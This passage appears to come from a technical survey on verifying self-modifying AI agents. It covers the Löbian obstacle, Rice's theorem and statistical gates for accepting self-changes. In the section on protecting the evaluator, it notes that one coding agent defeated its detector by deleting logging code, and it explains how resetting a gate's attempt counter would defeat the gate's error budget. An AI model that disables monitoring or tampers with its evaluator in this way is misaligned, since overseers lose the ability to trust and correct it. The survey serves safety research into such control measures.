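Let $S$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs. Write $\Box A$ for "$S$ proves $A$" and $S \vdash A$ for the fact that it does. Anyone who relies on $S$ presumably believes $\Box A \to A$, that if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true. Löb's theorem (1955) is that $S$ can prove this only about statements it can already prove:

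$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box A \to A), \text{ then } S \vdash A.$$

Löb's theorem states that a proof system can prove "if $A$ is provable, then $A$ is true" only if it can already prove $A$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". If $A$ is the statement $0 = 1$, the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

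The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods provide a sentence $C$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ proves $C$, then $A$", or $\Box C \to A$. Assume that $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$.

1. If $S$ proves $C$, it also proves $\Box C$, because it can check its own proof. From $C$ and $\Box C$ together, it proves $A$. All of this reasoning can take place inside $S$, so $S$ proves $\Box C \to \Box A$.
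2. Adding the assumption $\Box A \to A$ gives $\Box C \to A$.
3. That is equivalent to $C$, so $S$ proves $C$.
4. $S$ therefore proves $\Box C$ and, by step 2, $A$.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from version to version like tiles on a floor.

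Suppose version 1 of an agent takes an action only after proving in the formal system $S$ that the action is safe. It plans to build version 2, which follows the same rule and uses the same formal system but finds proofs faster.

1. Building version 2 is an action, so version 1 must prove it safe. It must show that any action $b$ that version 2 takes will be safe.
2. Version 1 reads version 2's code and proves that version 2 takes an action $b$ only if $S$ proves that $b$ is safe. In symbols, this gives $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$.
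3. What it needs is $\text{Safe}(b)$, so it has to prove $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves this only if it already proves $\text{Safe}(b)$.
5. Version 1 would therefore have to prove the safety of version 2's possible actions one by one, in advance.

This defeats the purpose of building a better successor. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions more intelligent than itself. They start from what they call the Vingean principle, which holds that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore rely on general facts about how the successor chooses. The most useful of these is that the successor acts only on proofs of safety, but Löb's theorem prevents version 1 from using this fact.

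None of this makes version 2 unsafe. An engineer who accepts that $S$ is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, can conclude in one line that version 2 will act safely. Version 1 can't draw that conclusion, even though it relies on $S$ for everything it does.

The problem also affects simpler kinds of trust. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems. When the assistant reports a proof, the agent cannot act on the report until it has checked every line of the proof itself, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed. The workshop notes *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describe the same difficulty for an agent that finds a theorem it wrote in its notebook a week ago. The agent knows that it must have proved the theorem, but still cannot conclude that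 the theorem is true.

Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, according to the abstract in MIRI's announcement *New report* (2015). They studied proofs because these were the best available model of abstract reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent doesn't prove anything about its successors, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from building them, but there is also no guarantee that they are safe.

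### Giving each successor a weaker system

One way round the obstacle is to use a descending chain of formal systems. Let $S_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $S_1$ add the axiom that $S_0$ is sound, let $S_2$ add the axiom that $S_1$ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in $S_5$ can trust a successor that reasons in $S_4$, because $S_5$ includes the axiom that $S_4$ is sound. Löb's theorem does not block this step, because $S_4$ is weaker than $S_5$.

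The drawback is that the chain must end. To reach version 20, version 1 must start at $S_{19}$, and version 20, at $S_0$, cannot approve a successor in this way. Each version can also prove fewer actions safe than the one before. *a simple model of the loebstacle* tries to avoid this by keeping every agent in one formal system, but such agents need special arguments to trust one another, and some fail to find any.

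Herreshoff devised a chain that never runs out, known as Marcello's waterfall. According to the workshop notes, it falls into the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) found the same problem in naive forms of self-trust. An agent with too little trust cannot build successors, but with too much, every version can leave the work to the next. For example, an agent that must install a security patch at some point proves that a later version will install it, so it waits. The next version has the same proof and also waits, so no version ever installs the patch.

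Two later designs avoid both problems. Agents built on the consistency waterfall, a modified waterfall, can trust an endless line of successors but not exact copies of themselves, so an agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. The other design, model polymorphism, relies on the fact that parent and successor act at different times. Its agents can trust exact copies about future decisions, but not about the decision they face now. Open Philanthropy's published reviews show that MIRI later took up this idea in work on HOL, a program for building and checking proofs.

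### Settling for probability

An agent could also require high confidence in its successor instead of proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. According to the workshop notes, this system is subject to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and Demski and colleagues add that nobody could feasibly run it on a computer.

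Demski and colleagues' own result concerns agents that maximise expected utility. They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent does not need to know what its later choices will be, only the rule by which it will make them. The assumptions are strong, however:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot trigger another self-modification. Agent 24's new editing command, which affected every later edit, would not qualify.
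- The agent can estimate how good its later choice will be without knowing what it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.
- The environment treats the agent according to its outward behaviour, not the way its code works, and the agent's separate choices do not work against each other.

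They call their results mathematical sketches. Even a finished theorem of this kind would show only that the agent keeps its goals, which may not be safe. It would also allow ties, in which removing a safeguard is exactly as good as changing nothing.

Demski and colleagues hope to relax the assumptions by using logical induction, a 2016 method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method has useful properties for reasoning about itself, but the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost arbitrary. An attempt to build a suitable decision theory on it also produced no tiling theorem.

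*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) weakens the requirement further, so that an agent's trust in its successor can be approximate and cover only a limited period. Someone then has to establish how good the approximation is, and the total error over many generations has to stay within a set limit.

### Checking actions instead of reasoning

An agent doesn't need to trust its successor's reasoning if something checks each of the successor's actions. The successor proposes an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a fixed checker goes through the proof line by line before allowing the action. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the checker has the actual proof of $\text{Safe}(b)$ and never has to infer safety from the fact that a proof exists. The shields and output contracts in the previous section work similarly, but use simpler checks instead of proofs.

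But the checker's reasoning can then never improve. To replace the checker with a faster or more powerful one, a successor would need the old checker to approve the new one's future decisions, and the obstacle returns. Checking also takes time at every step, and some proofs may be too long to write out. Weaver gives the example of an agent that can easily prove a proof exists but cannot carry out the astronomically long calculation that would produce it.

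Weaver therefore considers letting a proof of $\Box A$ permit an action whenever a proof of $A$ would. This solves the problem of the assistant, but not harder cases. For example, the agent might prove "$A$ is true or $S$ proves $A$" without proving either half. A proof of either half would permit the action, but a proof of the combined statement does not.

Weaver's solution adds the notion of assertibility to $S$. A statement is assertible if a perfect justification for it exists. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, so an agent could act on assertible statements. The extended system avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic assertible. This guarantee relies on a person outside the system who accepts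 that the original system is sound. The workshop notes examine a simpler version of the idea, in which the agent treats $A$, $\Box A$, $\Box\Box A$ and so on alike when it acts. According to the notes, this solves the notebook problem but not the original problem of the successor.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two new logics that remain consistent. The new logics remove a contradiction from the theory of reflective agents, but an agent using them to approve a successor would still need a description of the successor and its environment.

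### What Rice's theorem rules out

Most claims that AI safety is "undecidable" rest on a different theorem, Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which also applies to the coding agent. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program ever outputs a command to delete a file outside the repository. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that run finishes, outputs the forbidden command. The new program would output that command exactly when $M$ halts on $w$. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program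 halts on a given input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A gate can easily avoid the theorem's limit because it does not have to settle every case. It can accept the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are safe. The Dafny checker in Banerjee and colleagues' system does this by rejecting any program it cannot verify within a time limit. A developer can also design programs to keep the proof short, as with the single checking function for file operations.

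Rice's theorem rules out a universal procedure for deciding whether a successor is safe, no matter who runs it. The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent's trust in its own formal system, so it can arise even for a particular successor that an outsider could show to be safe in a short proof.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs. This is correct, but it rules out only a single procedure that works for every model, so showing that a particular agent is unverifiable would take more than Rice's theorem. The paper also argues that developers can construct provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations, and so should build alignment into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards.

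The proof for this construction must cover every permitted combination of operations, because operations that are safe separately can be harmful together, as with the clean-up tool and the richer memory. Melo and colleagues also propose guaranteeing that every model halts after finitely many steps. This removes one source of undecidability but does not ensure safety, because an agent can do harm, such as deleting a database, before it halts.

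For a single language model with fixed weights, the barrier to a proof is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. A model that reads at most 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check its response to each one, but that number has about 470,000 digits. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem hardly matter to a Gödel machine, which meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

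A self-evolving agent that writes its own tools is closer to the case Rice's theorem describes, because its gate may receive almost any program. The developer can require the agent to submit a proof with each candidate, since checking a proof is mechanical and usually much easier than finding one. The agent then loses every improvement it cannot prove safe, which could be most of them in open-ended work such as software repair.

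## Statistical tests for accepting each change

For most changes to a coding agent, developers have no proof that the change is an improvement, so they compare scores. The simplest gate runs the current agent and the changed version on a set of validation tasks and accepts the changed version if it scores higher. This greedy gate takes little compute and often works, but it will eventually accept a worse version.

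Suppose the incumbent solves 60% of tasks in the long run and the candidate solves 58%. If the two versions succeed and fail independently, the candidate will score higher by chance on about one in three sets of 200 validation tasks. With ten such candidates, the gate has about a 98% chance of accepting at least one.

Real agents can be at least this noisy. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) reports two runs of the same coding agent configuration on the same 52 programming problems. The agent solved 29 problems in one run and 36 in the other. A greedy gate comparing those two runs would have recorded a gain of 13 percentage points even though the agent had not changed.

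False gains also arise when a gate uses the same validation tasks in every round. The agent learns from its results on those tasks, so later candidates do better on them than on other tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured the combined effect of noise and reuse in agents that edited their own prompts, memory and workflow. On average, 45.59% of the updates that a greedy gate accepted did not improve the agent.

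### Small losses that add up

When developers want a change that makes the agent cheaper or simpler but not better, they use a noninferiority test, which checks only whether the candidate is worse than the current agent by less than a set margin. Ten changes that may each lose one point can lose ten in total. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

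Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software, which American regulators then approved only in fixed versions. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A candidate could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it gained on the other.

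In one simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Any single proposal met the rule, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

| Gate compares each candidate with | Steady decline: final specificity / sensitivity | Decline and improvement: final specificity / sensitivity |
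|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates) | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

In one simulation, comparing each new version with the last approved one let the software lose about 7 points over 200 steps. Comparing with the first version prevented that loss, but in the other simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained, because a version that had declined could still score higher than the original. Only the gate in the last row did well in both simulations.

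Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it does not show how often bio-creep would happen in practice. Bio-creep is more of a concern with a self-evolving agent, because the agent's search favours changes that pass the gate.

The gate in the last row limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of fifteen steps. If that limit covered the software's whole life, with no end date, the gate would use up its allowance and approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead fully review the software every couple of years, with an automatic gate handling the changes in between.

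### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they have since revised, do set a limit for the agent's whole life. They keep the outline of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replace the proof with a statistical test. Their gate tolerates no loss: the candidate has to show a higher average score than the incumbent. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them cheaply on development tasks.
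2. The gate fixes everything the decision depends on: the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of sampling tasks and the test.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and reserves an error allowance for it, before anyone sees a result.
4. It runs both versions on fresh tasks and records the difference in score on each task. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence crosses a threshold set by the allowance.
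5. It logs the outcome. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its allowance.

Screening results do not count as evidence in step 4. The agent chose this candidate because it did well in screening, so those results probably overstate its performance.

### E-values and repeated looking

Wu and colleagues measure the evidence with an e-value, a nonnegative number calculated from the data. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is better.

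One way to build an e-value is to bet on the candidate. The gate starts with a capital of 1. On task $i$, let $X_i$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, which lies between −1 and 1. The gate stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of its capital, chosen in advance, and after $n$ tasks it holds

$$E_n = (1+\lambda X_1)(1+\lambda X_2)\cdots(1+\lambda X_n).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a task that only the candidate solves multiplies the capital by 1.5. A task that only the incumbent solves halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, $X_i$ averages zero or less, so the expected capital cannot rise above 1.

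The gate accepts a change when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error allowance. An allowance of 0.025 gives a threshold of 40. Nine wins without a loss bring the capital to 38.4, and a tenth brings it to 57.7, which passes the threshold.

An ordinary significance test requires the developer to fix the number of tasks beforehand. If she checks after every hundred tasks and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of accepting a useless change by luck. With an e-value, she can check as often as she likes. Suppose the gate stops as soon as its capital reaches 40. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, which is also a betting strategy, so the average capital for a useless candidate is still at most 1. If such a candidate reached 40 with probability $p$, the average would be at least $40p$. Hence $p$ is at most 1/40, or 0.025, however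 often she checks, a result known as Ville's inequality.

The gate must set its stakes before the results they apply to are available. Wu and colleagues divide the starting capital equally among four fixed values of $\lambda$ and add up what the four bets earn. Running four bets and reporting only the most successful one would break the guarantee.

### Dividing the error budget

Because the chances of error add up over many attempts, Wu and colleagues set an error budget for the whole sequence. With a budget of 5%, attempt $k$ can receive

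$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

which is 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third.

The guarantee follows from the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If attempt $k$ wrongly accepts a candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, then

$$P(\text{any wrong acceptance}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} \;=\; 0.05\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right) \;=\; 0.05.$$

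In the last sum, the $-\tfrac12$ from the first attempt cancels the $+\tfrac12$ from the second, and so on, leaving only the initial 1.

The attempts do not have to be independent, which matters because the agent builds its twelfth candidate from what it learned in the first eleven. But each test must stay within its allowance whatever happened before it.

With at least 95% probability, then, every accepted change raises the average score, so version 20 is better than version 19, which is better than version 18, and so on back to version 1. This probability applies to the whole sequence, including versions that nobody had written when the developer set up the gate. The scoring rule and the distribution of tasks must stay the same throughout.

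Mistakes in this arithmetic do not cause errors when the program runs. Sengupta wanted allowances that shrink more slowly, but found that the allowances given by the obvious formula add up to 1.69 times the intended budget.

### How many tasks a gate needs

A gate that never accepts anything also keeps within its error budget. The practical question is how much evidence it takes to accept a real improvement. Wu and colleagues answer this for a simple test that uses a fixed number of pairs, where a pair is one task run by both versions. The test accepts if the average gain over $n$ pairs exceeds

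$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the true gain is $\mu$ and the developer accepts a probability $\beta$ of missing it. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the measured average is no more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)/n}$ below $\mu$. The test is then sure to accept if $\mu$ is larger than the two square roots together, which means

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

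For a true gain of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and a 90% chance of detecting it, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Attempt | Error allowance | Pairs that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | about 9,500 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | about 20,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000000005 | about 39,800 |

The number of pairs depends on the logarithm of the allowance, so it only quadruples between the first row and the last, while the allowance shrinks by a factor of 500 billion. An agent can therefore make many attempts with a fairly modest increase in the pairs needed for each. Smaller gains require far more pairs, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gain. Detecting a gain of one point takes about 236,000 pairs at the first attempt.

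If an agent improves through many changes, most of the gains have to be small. Nineteen changes that take it from solving 20% of tasks to solving 50% add an average of about 1.6 points each. Even if every attempt succeeded, the formula gives a total of about 2.7 million pairs, but SWE-bench Verified, the source of Sengupta's 52 problems, has only 500. That total is enough for one simple test, but it isn't a minimum. If the two versions get the same result on most tasks, a test that takes this into account needs far fewer pairs.

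### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a problem small enough that the right answers are known. A program estimates integrals by dividing a range into intervals, and the "agent" changes the number of intervals. The score is the share of 36 integrals that the program gets right within a tolerance. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds each and compared several gates, including one that accepted any candidate that did better on eight screening tasks.

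At a tolerance of 0.001, that screening gate accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of trajectories. The full gate accepted none in any trajectory, so the true rate of such trajectories is below about 0.19% with 95% confidence. Its final score was also slightly higher, 77.66% against 75.82%, but it used about nine times as many pairs.

The experiment gives stronger support for retesting a candidate on fresh data than for the error budget. A gate that allowed a 5% error on every attempt, with no overall budget, also made no mistakes, finished at 77.68% and used fewer pairs. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

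In a set of artificial trajectories with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of trajectories with a wrong acceptance from between 3.35% and 3.95% to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which don't lower the score. But with the budget, the gate missed more real improvements and finished with lower scores in all four settings.

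Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on two attempted changes to a real learning system, an image classifier. The first candidate, trained with a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent by 11.9 points on 25,000 pairs, and the gate accepted it. The second was 0.43 points better on the development images, but on 25,000 fresh pairs it did better than the incumbent on 401 and worse on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. A greedy gate using the development score would have accepted it. Two attempts are too few to check an error rate, and a classifier processes images much faster than an agent repairs software.

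### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues tried two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate on language-model agents, with 200 validation tasks for each benchmark. One version never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs. This is unsurprising because, by the formulas above, the simple test with 200 pairs and an allowance of 0.025 accepts an update only if the measured gain exceeds 19 points.

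Their own gate, TRUST, has the weaker aim of limiting the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts, rather than preventing every bad acceptance. Each acceptance allows more risk later, because one mistake is a smaller share of twenty acceptances than of two. A language model reads the history and recommends how much of the remaining budget to use on each candidate. Bad recommendations can waste the budget, but they do not weaken the guarantee.

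The experiments covered two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two language models. Each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds, and the table shows averages over all six. PACE is a gate that tests each change separately, with no limit for the whole sequence.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent |
|---|---|---|
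| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' gate, better version | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |

TRUST rejected nearly all of the bad changes that the greedy gate accepted. Its largest fall in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy gate. Its final gain was only about one point higher, a difference too small to establish with five runs per combination.

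The 2.78% figure is a measurement, and the theorem behind TRUST guarantees much less. In these experiments, an update counted as bad under the theorem only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, and the limit on the expected share of such updates was 30%. The gate compares each candidate only with the current version, so bio-creep can occur here too. Ten successive losses of 9 points could take an agent from 95% to 5% without any of the updates counting as bad.

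More validation data would not close the gap, because a candidate that is 5 points worse meets the criterion "less than 10 points worse", and a larger sample makes the test more likely to accept it. TRUST performed well partly because it had only 200 tasks. With so few, even a tolerant test required a clear result, and it accepted only 11% to 21% of real improvements.

A limit on the share of bad updates also suits performance better than safety. An agent that makes twenty good changes and one bad one has probably improved overall, but the good changes do not make up for the bad one if it removes the check on file paths.

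### Fresh tasks and reused ones

All these guarantees depend on how the gate obtains its tasks. Wu and colleagues' proof requires new tasks to be drawn after the candidate is fixed. Feng and colleagues' gate meets this requirement by using data from patients seen after each proposal, but those data exist only once the software is in use. Before deployment, the developer needs a large stock of tasks that the agent has never seen.

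Wu and colleagues allow the gate to draw repeatedly from a fixed pool, even if some tasks come up twice, as long as it draws at random and the claim concerns only that pool. For the image classifier, the pool held 49,968 images. Reusing a pool would be risky for an agent with a memory. If a candidate had stored the answers to the pool's tasks, its score on the pool really would be higher and the gate would be right to certify the gain, but the agent would be no better at anything else.

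TRUST returns its 200 tasks to the pool after every round and corrects for the reuse by requiring stronger evidence. At the setting used in the experiments, this correction assumes that a candidate truly 10 points worse than the incumbent will still score at least 8 points worse, on average, on tasks the gate has used before. This is plausible if the agent receives only a vague summary of its earlier mistakes. If the agent keeps the failed cases in memory, reuse could inflate a bad candidate's score by much more than 2 points.

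Gao and colleagues offer no way to find the right size of correction from data. In one set of runs, the share of non-improving updates fell from 23% with no correction to 10% with the standard correction and zero with one three times as large.

### When the tasks change

A gate certifies that a candidate is better on a stated distribution of tasks, so the candidate may no longer be better if the tasks change. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the performance of each version rose and fell over time, and the candidates peaked when the current version was at its lowest. Every candidate was worse on average but looked better at certain moments. With the error-budget gate, sensitivity and specificity averaged 69% over the run, compared with 71% for software that never changed.

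The agent itself may cause the change, because people may give an improved version harder work. Performative prediction, a theory introduced by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, covers models whose use alters the data they later encounter. According to Sengupta's summary of one of its results, repeated retraining leads to a stable point, where retraining on the data the model brings about no longer changes the model. This happens if a small change to the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the model's errors depend on its parameters in a well-behaved way. The result does not show that the stable point is safe, and Sengupta warns that its conditions may fail for large language models.

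Sengupta's own system, SEA, tries to build this effect into the gate. It leaves the language model's weights fixed and lets the agent edit its instructions, step limits and tools. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower limit $G$ on the candidate's gain, and accepts an edit only if

$$G - s\,W \;\ge\; -\tau.$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the two versions' score distributions. When both versions have the same number of scores, $W$ is the average gap between scores of the same rank. The sensitivity $s$ sets how strongly this distance counts against the edit, and $\tau$ is the tolerated loss. If $G$ is 0.03, $W$ is 0.08 and $s$ is 0.5, the left side is −0.01, so a gate with no tolerance rejects an edit that it would have accepted without the correction.

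The weak point is $s$, which the developer has to choose. Sengupta knows of no way to estimate it during operation with a guarantee of its own. $W$ also comes from running both versions on the same batch of tasks, so before release it contains no information about what users will ask for next. Two versions could have identical scores, and so a $W$ of zero, but attract very different tasks from users.

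Sengupta acknowledges that the parts of this gate have proofs but their combination does not. He rightly notes that when a theorem's assumptions fail, its conclusion is no longer guaranteed but may still be true. The experiments cannot settle whether the guarantee holds for the combined gate. The gate accepted no edits in the one run that used it, and Sengupta switched it off for the main comparisons because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system.

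### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Wu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot alter the test. They place the evaluator, access to the confirmation tasks, the code that calculates the evidence, and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate may change or bypass.

An agent that could restart the gate and reset the attempt counter would receive an allowance of 2.5% each time. After forty restarts, the allowances would add up to 100%, far above the 5% limit.

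The list of protected components may have to be longer. When Zhang and colleagues' agent defeated its detector by removing the logging code, a statistical gate would have made matters worse by certifying the altered agent. The agent would have scored perfectly on fresh tasks, and its e-value would have risen quickly without any error in the calculation. The protected layer therefore has to include whatever produces the evaluator's input, such as the program that records which files the agent touched.

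This protection limits what the agent may improve. Switching to a better evaluator would change the protected layer, and a certificate issued under the old evaluator cannot justify that change. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for it, so in practice people have to examine it.

### A rising average and a rare harm

Even when every assumption holds, the gates of Wu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and Sengupta test an average score. Like the Gödel machine with the lenient penalty, they can therefore accept a change whose extra repairs outweigh its extra overwriting. If the repair rate rises by 5 percentage points while overwriting goes from 1 task in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and each overwrite counts as a failed task, the average still rises by about 0.049. The candidate would overwrite files about ten times in 9,500 tasks, and a developer who looked for this would notice it. A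 harm a hundred times rarer would most likely not occur in the sample.

A heavier penalty would have stopped the Gödel machine, but it would make gains much harder to detect with the tests above. Those tests need scores within a fixed range, so if the penalty for an overwrite were 100 times the reward for a repair, the developer would have to scale down all the other scores to fit. A gain of 0.05 would become about 0.0005, and the simple test would need roughly ten thousand times as many pairs to detect it.

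A separate test for the harm avoids this problem, but it can't require every change to improve safety. Most useful changes have no effect on how often the agent overwrites files, so that requirement would reject nearly all of them. The test has to check instead that the candidate is no worse than the current version, within some margin, and the losses this margin allows can add up from one version to the next. Testing every version against one fixed limit, such as 1 overwrite in 10,000 tasks, prevents this buildup. However, the developer then has to measure a very rare event directly, and an average over a few thousand tasks estimates such a low rate poorly.

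## Mathematical limits on safe, open-ended self-improvement

The statistical gates in the previous section can limit wrong acceptances over any number of attempts, but so can a gate that rejects every change. Keeping a guarantee while the agent keeps improving is harder. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 set limits on doing both for three guarantees: that the agent can still learn from data, that the gate accepts few unsafe changes, and that each accepted change raises an average score. Only the second directly concerns harm.

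### When an agent outgrows its data

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when a self-changing agent keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory. The guarantee is that, given enough examples, a learner will very probably pick a model almost as accurate as the best one available to it. The number of examples needed depends on the set of available models, but not on the distribution the data come from.

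The guarantee requires a set of models with limited flexibility, or capacity. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. In an example from the paper, an agent uses the sign of a polynomial to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative. Polynomials of degree up to $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. The agent raises the degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility on the data it has.

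Suppose the agent has 20 examples. Once the degree reaches 19, some polynomial fits any set of labels, even random ones. A perfect score is then no evidence that the agent will label the next number correctly, although every increase in the degree may have looked like an improvement. If the degree could never exceed 5 and the agent had several thousand examples, a high score would be good evidence.

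Wang and colleagues put every model the agent could reach through its self-modifications into one set, the reachable envelope. They prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if this envelope has a finite VC dimension. Both halves of the proof use standard results:

- **If the VC dimension is finite**, there is a number of examples at which the measured accuracy of every model in the envelope is probably close to its true accuracy. It then makes no difference which model the agent moves to, or why.
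- **If it is infinite**, take any number of examples $m$. The envelope can match every labelling of some set of $2m$ points. Let the data come evenly from those points, with labels fixed in advance by coin tosses. The learner sees at most half the points and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Some model in the envelope gets them all right. No value of $m$ is therefore enough for every distribution.

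The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution. It applies to the whole envelope, which can be far more flexible than any one version. An agent that runs one fixed program at a time has a single model available at any moment, with a VC dimension of zero, but the programs it could write over the years may together match any labelling.

On a real computer, the envelope is always finite. If the agent can rewrite 100,000 bytes of code and text around a fixed model, it has at most $2^{800{,}000}$ possible versions, so the VC dimension for a yes-or-no prediction is at most 800,000. Real agents therefore meet the theorem's condition, but in practice they also need enough data for their capacity.

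Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate, which accepts a change only if the error on validation data falls by a set margin and the new set of models stays inside an envelope whose capacity the developer capped in advance. The agent can reuse the same validation data for every change because the error bound covers the whole envelope at once. But this bound requires a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, the measurement error is $\sqrt{K/n}$ for capacity $K$ and $n$ validation examples. With a capacity of 800,000, reducing the error to 5 percentage points would take about 320 million examples. Gates that draw fresh tasks for each candidate need far fewer examples per decision.

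### Learnability and harm

An agent can keep its learning guarantee and still be dangerous. For example, an agent that can only switch between two programs, one that repairs code and one that deletes it, has an envelope small enough to meet the theorem's condition. But nothing prevents the agent from choosing the second program if its score rewards deleting code.

Losing the guarantee doesn't make an agent dangerous either. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including the artificial one in the proof. Large neural networks can often memorise random labels yet still learn well from real data. Wang and colleagues do construct agents that cross the boundary, but assume a utility function that rewards extra capacity for its own sake.

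The theorem's connection to safety is indirect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that developers depend on being able to correct an agent after it has changed. If a developer shows the coding agent fifty cases in which it should not have published a password, a very flexible agent could memorise those cases and otherwise behave as before. The risk is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it for any particular agent. Capping capacity would not be enough to prevent it, because an agent with few available models can still ignore corrections.

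### A limit on gates that classify changes

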